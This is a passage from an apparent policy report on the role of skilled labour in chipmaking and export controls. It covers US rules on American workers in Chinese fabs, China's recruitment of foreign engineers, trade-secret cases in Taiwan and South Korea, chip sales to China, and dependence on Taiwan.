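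The benefits would arrive at different times. Better yields could increase the supply of large processors within months, though CoWoS packaging yields have little room to improve. AI could also design better chips, which would provide more computing power without extra fab workers. Dean expected this to have a modest effect, with the average AI chip being 2.4 times as efficient as an H100 by 2027 rather than 2.2 times. Converting existing lines would still mean waiting for machines. New fabs would take longest, so AI that arrived at the end of 2027 would probably have little effect on the number of finished cleanrooms before 2029 or 2030.

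## Labour and the strategy of export controls

The United States tries to limit how many advanced AI chips China can buy or make, and some of its rules apply to people as well as goods. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them, according to Covington (2022). It also restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese fabs. The department later added more equipment controls through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

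Chipmaking machines need constant servicing, which the US restricts more tightly in China than its allies do. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't service machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The lithography machines ASML services in China are older models, because it has never sold an extreme-ultraviolet machine there.

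### The rule on American workers

From 12 October 2022, "US persons" needed a licence to support the development or production of certain chips in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022). The term includes citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, as ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* explains. It also covers American companies. Fortune (2022) described this rule as the first time that export controls on China had extended to people.

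The toolmakers reacted within days. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022) reported that they had pulled all support staff from nearly every Chinese fab they worked with, including those of SMIC, China's largest maker of logic chips, and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. At YMTC they stopped supporting existing machines and suspended the installation of new ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support*. Fudzilla reported that ASML told its American staff not to serve any Chinese customers while it worked out which fabs the rule covered.

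Chinese companies employed Americans, some in top positions. The founders of two toolmakers, AMEC and ACM Research, were US persons, according to RSIS (2022). YMTC's chief executive, who held a US passport, had stepped down shortly before the rule took effect. Fortune, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and specialists. But people can escape the rule by changing nationality. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, had become a Chinese citizen again by 2025.

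The withdrawal did not stop YMTC. One person familiar with the company expected it to keep some lines running on stockpiled parts, according to Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*. In early 2025 TechInsights found a YMTC memory chip with about 270 active layers, up from 232 in its best chip of 2022. YMTC managed without American engineers, though it might have advanced faster with them.

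In October 2023 the Commerce Department narrowed the rule so that it would not "unduly" limit Americans who work for American and allied companies, Mondaq reported. The version in force in August 2026, published in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, covers people who authorise shipments of foreign-made items to advanced Chinese fabs, and people who deliver or service those items. It excludes clerical work and most packaging. The table shows how the American rules apply to someone who services a Dutch or Japanese machine at an advanced Chinese fab.

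| Worker | Employer | Licence needed under the US-persons rule? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Chinese company | Yes, and the government will normally refuse it |
| US citizen | Dutch or Japanese toolmaker | No |
| Chinese citizen living in China | Dutch or Japanese toolmaker | No |
| Chinese citizen living in China | Chinese company | No |

An American who works for a Chinese chipmaker but only analyses its yields may fall outside the rule, which covers only work directly related to supplying or servicing particular items. Few engineers would want to risk prosecution, since breaking export law is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

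Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would extend the American ban on servicing to allied companies. If allies didn't match American controls within 150 days, the US would apply its own rules to foreign machines that depend on American technology. According to Senate Democrats, the bill would cut off servicing and technical support to every facility run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. A House committee approved it in April 2026, TrendForce reported, and by July senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. It was still a proposal in early December. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet.

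### Can China make advanced chips without foreign experts?

Export controls could be more effective if they restricted skilled labour as well as goods. Few people have the tacit knowledge that advanced fabs depend on, and most of them live in Taiwan, South Korea, the US, Japan or the Netherlands. If these countries can stop them from working for Chinese companies, China will struggle to make advanced chips even with smuggled machines.

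The best evidence that China needs foreign experience comes from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Reuters found that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. People who knew the project said that it would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

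The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips in 2019. If China took half as long, it would produce commercial chips in 2034. China has the advantage of knowing that the method works, but it can't buy the mirrors that Germany's Zeiss makes for ASML. Recruiting more ASML veterans would not immediately solve that problem, because polishing the mirrors is a separate skill.

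The laboratory is also trying to train new experts. About 100 recent graduates take apart lithography components and put them back together while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. This is a slow way to learn what an ASML engineer already knows, but the project can use the recordings to train others.

SMIC's progress also depended on Liang Mong-song, who had led research at TSMC and then worked for Samsung before becoming SMIC's joint chief executive in 2017. In a 2020 resignation letter, which he did not act on, he wrote that he and about 2,000 engineers had taken the company from 28-nanometre chips to developing 7-nanometre ones in three years. Huawei put a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a phone in 2023. In December 2025 TechInsights identified a denser version and placed it near the 5-nanometre generation.

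SMIC did this without extreme-ultraviolet machines, using the same repeated patterning that had caused trouble for Intel, and its engineers are getting better at it. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's AI processors had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year. If defects land at random, their density fell by 43%. But SMIC is not obviously catching up with TSMC. Its 7-nanometre phone processor came about five years after TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips, and its denser process followed TSMC's 5-nanometre one by about as long.

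A chipmaker needs more than experienced staff. Many of the TSMC staff whom Chinese companies reportedly hired in 2019 and 2020 went to two new chipmakers, in Wuhan and Jinan. The Wuhan company, HSMC, made a former head of research at TSMC its chief executive, but it ran out of money and closed in 2021 without producing a chip.

### How many experts does China need?

China has plenty of science and engineering graduates. CSET projected in 2021 that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates in these fields in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the US. The difference is much larger below doctoral level, with well over a million people a year finishing engineering degrees in China.

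Chinese chipmakers nevertheless report shortages. According to a 2021 industry white paper, the industry employed about 541,000 people in 2020 and would need about 766,500 by 2023, with a shortage of more than 200,000. That shortage is close to the difference between the two headcounts, 225,500, so it may be little more than the expected growth in jobs, counting few or no new recruits. The figure is no better than the American projections as a measure of lost chip production. China's most important shortage is probably of people who have already started up an advanced chipmaking process.

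This supports the idea that few people have the necessary skills, but it weakens the case for controls, because if a few veterans can lead 2,000 local engineers, China doesn't need to recruit many veterans. According to Reuters, signing bonuses in the recruitment drive that China began in 2019 started at 3 million to 5 million yuan, or $420,000 to $700,000. At the higher figure, signing bonuses for 100 veterans would total $70 million, less than a third of the price of one ASML extreme-ultraviolet machine.

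China also needs enough machines to make use of these people. An engineer who joins SMIC from TSMC has to give up methods that rely on extreme-ultraviolet lithography, and new recruits can't practise on a machine the company doesn't have. Controls on equipment therefore make the people China hires less useful, and this is probably more dependable than trying to stop them from moving.

### Can governments stop them from moving?

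Reuters reports that recruiters have easily worked around the existing barriers. They looked for recently retired Chinese-born ASML engineers, because these people knew the technology but faced fewer professional constraints. Recruits received identity cards in false names. European privacy law limits what ASML can find out about former staff, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce abroad. ASML won $845 million in 2019 from a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and continued to work in Beijing.

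Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quotes one prominent China watcher who, after the Reuters investigation, called the recruitment a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The Dutch government is preparing rules that would require research institutions to screen staff who work with sensitive technology. Screening could keep some people away from secrets, but it would do little to stop an engineer from moving to Shenzhen after 20 years at ASML.

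Taiwan has gone further. In 2021 its labour ministry told recruitment firms to remove advertisements for jobs in mainland China. Since 2022 its National Security Act has made it a crime to copy, use or disclose trade secrets from designated core technologies, including chipmaking processes more advanced than 14 nanometres. In March 2025 investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies for illegal recruitment. They accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to hire people in Taiwan.

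The first company indicted under the core-technology provisions was the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with machines. Chen Li-ming left TSMC to work for the unit, and from 2023 to 2025 he asked former colleagues for confidential documents, including details of the 2-nanometre process, to help it win orders. The judge said Chen mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work, according to Newsday.

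In April 2026 the court gave Chen ten years in prison and three other former TSMC employees between two and six years. According to Taipei Times, the court gave the subsidiary a suspended sentence and ordered it to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury, about $5 million in total. Neither the court nor Tokyo Electron's own inquiry found that the company had organised the theft. The subsidiary accepted the verdict (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). In July the Supreme Court made Chen's sentence final.

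That month prosecutors brought their first case under the Act over an alleged attempt to take core chip technology to China. They accused a former TSMC deputy manager of copying 21 confidential documents for use at a company he was helping to set up there. One of his proposals, the "Blue Ocean Plan", was to recruit workers from Taiwan's chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026). TSMC detected the copying through its monitoring systems and reportedly recovered every document before any reached China.

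The defendants in both cases allegedly copied documents, which gave prosecutors more evidence. An engineer who takes only what he remembers is much harder to catch, and his experience may be worth more than the documents. Nobody outside China knows how many people have left this way, so the number of convictions is a poor measure of how well the law works.

South Korea has similar laws, and leaking a national core technology there carries at least three years in prison. In December 2025 prosecutors indicted ten people accused of helping CXMT copy a Samsung memory process. They said one former Samsung employee had written out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. CXMT then hired more people from Samsung, which suggests that it also needed engineers who knew how to use the notes. The case matters for AI because CXMT is trying to make HBM.

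Korean companies also use contracts that forbid staff to join a rival for a fixed period. An HBM researcher left SK Hynix in 2022 and joined Micron despite a two-year ban. A Seoul court ordered him to stop in early 2024, when only about five months of the ban remained.

Because Micron is an American company, that ruling protected SK Hynix but did not keep know-how from China. TSMC is likewise suing Wei-Jen Lo, a former research executive who joined Intel in 2025. Laws and contracts that keep experts at home can slow new fabs in the US as well as in China. They probably restrict American companies more than Chinese ones, because Intel and Micron have to obey foreign courts if they want to do business in Taiwan and South Korea.

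Another difficulty with a ban on servicing is that the engineers who do the work already live in China. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire local people for most of these jobs. If the companies left, Chinese fabs could hire the same engineers at higher pay. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without their makers' support. ChinaTalk considers that unlikely and expects spare parts, such as the lasers in lithography machines, to be a bigger problem than labour.

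### Are chips sold to China lost to everyone else?

If chip supply can't grow quickly, every accelerator that Nvidia sells to a Chinese company is one that other customers can't buy. The US government has partly accepted this argument. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200, an older accelerator, to China. Exporters had to show that production for China would not divert factory capacity from American customers.

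The argument holds under three conditions. The chips sold to China must use an input that the industry has run out of, such as HBM. Suppliers must be unable to make more of it in the period in question. And another buyer must want the chips and have a powered data centre to put them in.

When memory supply limits accelerator production, selling older accelerators to China can take more compute from other countries than China gains. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, so the memory in a million H200s would be enough for about 490,000 B300s. A B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200 at the 16-bit calculations common in training. Selling China a million H200s would thus deprive other buyers of compute equal to about 1.1 million H200s. This assumes that the same production lines could make either kind of memory stack and that there was enough packaging and logic capacity for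 the B300s.

Nvidia rejects the argument. In 2025, when Congress considered a bill to give American buyers priority, the company said that it never deprived American customers in order to serve the rest of the world. It has an interest in saying so, but its case is stronger for chips it has already made. In 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock and orders of the H20, a slower chip designed for China, after the government restricted its sale. Selling the H20s already in a warehouse would have taken very little from American buyers.

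Over a longer period, Chinese orders can pay for new capacity. The loss to other buyers is

loss elsewhere = chips sold to China × (1 − r)

where r is the share of those chips that suppliers replace with extra production. If China buys a million accelerators and suppliers can replace only a tenth of them in the first year, other buyers lose 900,000. If r rises to 0.8 after four years, they lose 200,000 for every million sold. These values of r are invented, but the direction is clear. A shortage of skilled workers keeps r low for longer, though in the short run the shortages of memory and machines matter more.

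The predictability of export policy also affects r. HBM makers won't build a line for Chinese customers if they expect the US government to cancel the licences. If the government then unexpectedly approves a large sale, suppliers have to use capacity they had planned for other buyers. A steady policy of allowing sales would take less from those buyers than an unpredictable one, though it would also give China more chips.

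Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027, so the argument probably holds until then for newly made accelerators. The argument is weaker for logic, because the H200 uses an older process than the 3-nanometre one that is now scarce. However, TSMC could convert some of its production lines for the older process to 3-nanometre work if it had fewer orders for them.

Even where the argument holds, it adds less to the case for export controls than it seems to. Suppose the US and its allies have 90 units of compute and China has 10, a ratio of 9 to 1. If the allies lose five units to China, the ratio falls to 5.7. If China gains five units and the allies lose none, it falls to 6. Nearly all the change comes from China's gain, so someone who cares about the American lead should worry about chip sales to China whether or not supply is fixed. The argument matters more to an American AI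 company that is waiting for chips.

It also assumes that Chinese companies would otherwise have no access to the chips. These companies can rent accelerators in other countries, so a chip that goes to Malaysia instead of Shanghai may still train a Chinese model.

### How long the world will depend on Taiwan

The US and Japan have both subsidised TSMC's fabs partly to depend less on Taiwan for advanced chips, but arithmetic alone makes the change slow. If Taiwan has a share s of TSMC's capacity, total capacity grows by a factor g, and a share f of the growth is abroad, then

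Taiwan's new share = (s + (1 − f)(g − 1)) ÷ g

About 30% of the plants TSMC is planning are outside Taiwan. If Taiwan has 90% of TSMC's capacity today and 30% of new capacity is built abroad, Taiwan's share will still be 80% when total capacity has doubled. At 14% growth a year, doubling takes a little over five years. To cut Taiwan's share to half by then, TSMC would have to build 90% of its new capacity abroad.

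The American subsidies may end well before then. As Congress wrote the CHIPS Act, its tax credit for fabs covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. A company that starts on time can still claim the credit when the fab opens, but one that decides in 2028 to build another fab can't count on it.

Labour is one reason TSMC keeps most of its growth in Taiwan, where it has its engineers, suppliers and research, but the effect of labour is hard to separate from that of the other reasons. TSMC also saves money by building in Taiwan, and the Taiwanese government wants the newest processes to stay there. In late 2025 officials described a rule that would keep TSMC's overseas fabs two generations behind those in Taiwan, however many engineers were available in Phoenix.

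Wafer counts also understate dependence on Taiwan, because TSMC's Arizona fab still needs help from Taiwan's engineers and packaging plants. If a blockade cut off Taiwan, the fab would keep its machines and local staff, but it would lose much of its technical support, and some of its chips would be unusable until other plants could package them. Training local engineers to run the fab on their own would make it more secure, even if its output didn't rise.

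Tacit knowledge gives Taiwan some protection as well. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could take control of the company by force, because its fabs depend on constant contact with partners in Europe, Japan and the US. An invader who captured the buildings would still need cooperative engineers, along with parts and software from abroad. That might deter China from attacking to gain chips, but it would do less to deter an attack for other reasons, and the rest of the world would still lose most of its supply of AI chips.

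### Do controls make China learn faster?

Critics argue that controls push China to train its own people and improve its own machines. When American engineers left YMTC, local staff had to learn to maintain the equipment themselves. Chinese toolmakers also gained customers who had previously preferred foreign machines, and toolmakers learn what to fix by working closely with customers. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act could speed this up, particularly in etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are already at or near the standard that advanced chips require. But in lithography, losing ASML's older machines might cripple advanced chipmaking in China for years.

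The timing partly supports the critics. China's drive to recruit chip experts abroad began in 2019, a year after the US started pressing the Dutch government to block sales of ASML's most advanced machines. China then made integrated circuits a top-level subject at its universities, which helped them open new departments and doctoral programmes. But China had set up a large national fund for the chip industry in 2014, before any of these controls, so it would have tried to become self-sufficient anyway. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and led private companies such as Huawei to join it.

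Controls have also reduced the practice that Chinese engineers get, because a fab with fewer machines can run fewer experiments. Reuters' sources said that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. The controls may therefore speed up learning at Chinese toolmakers while slowing it at Chinese chipmakers, at least until domestic machines are good enough to replace foreign ones.

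How much the critics' objection matters depends on when AI compute will matter most. Suppose controls halve China's output of AI chips until 2030 but let it replace ASML's machines in 2035 instead of 2040. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, China would have far fewer chips then, and its gain in 2035 might come too late to matter. If that kind of AI takes until the late 2030s, the controls would have given China a complete chip industry of its own by then.
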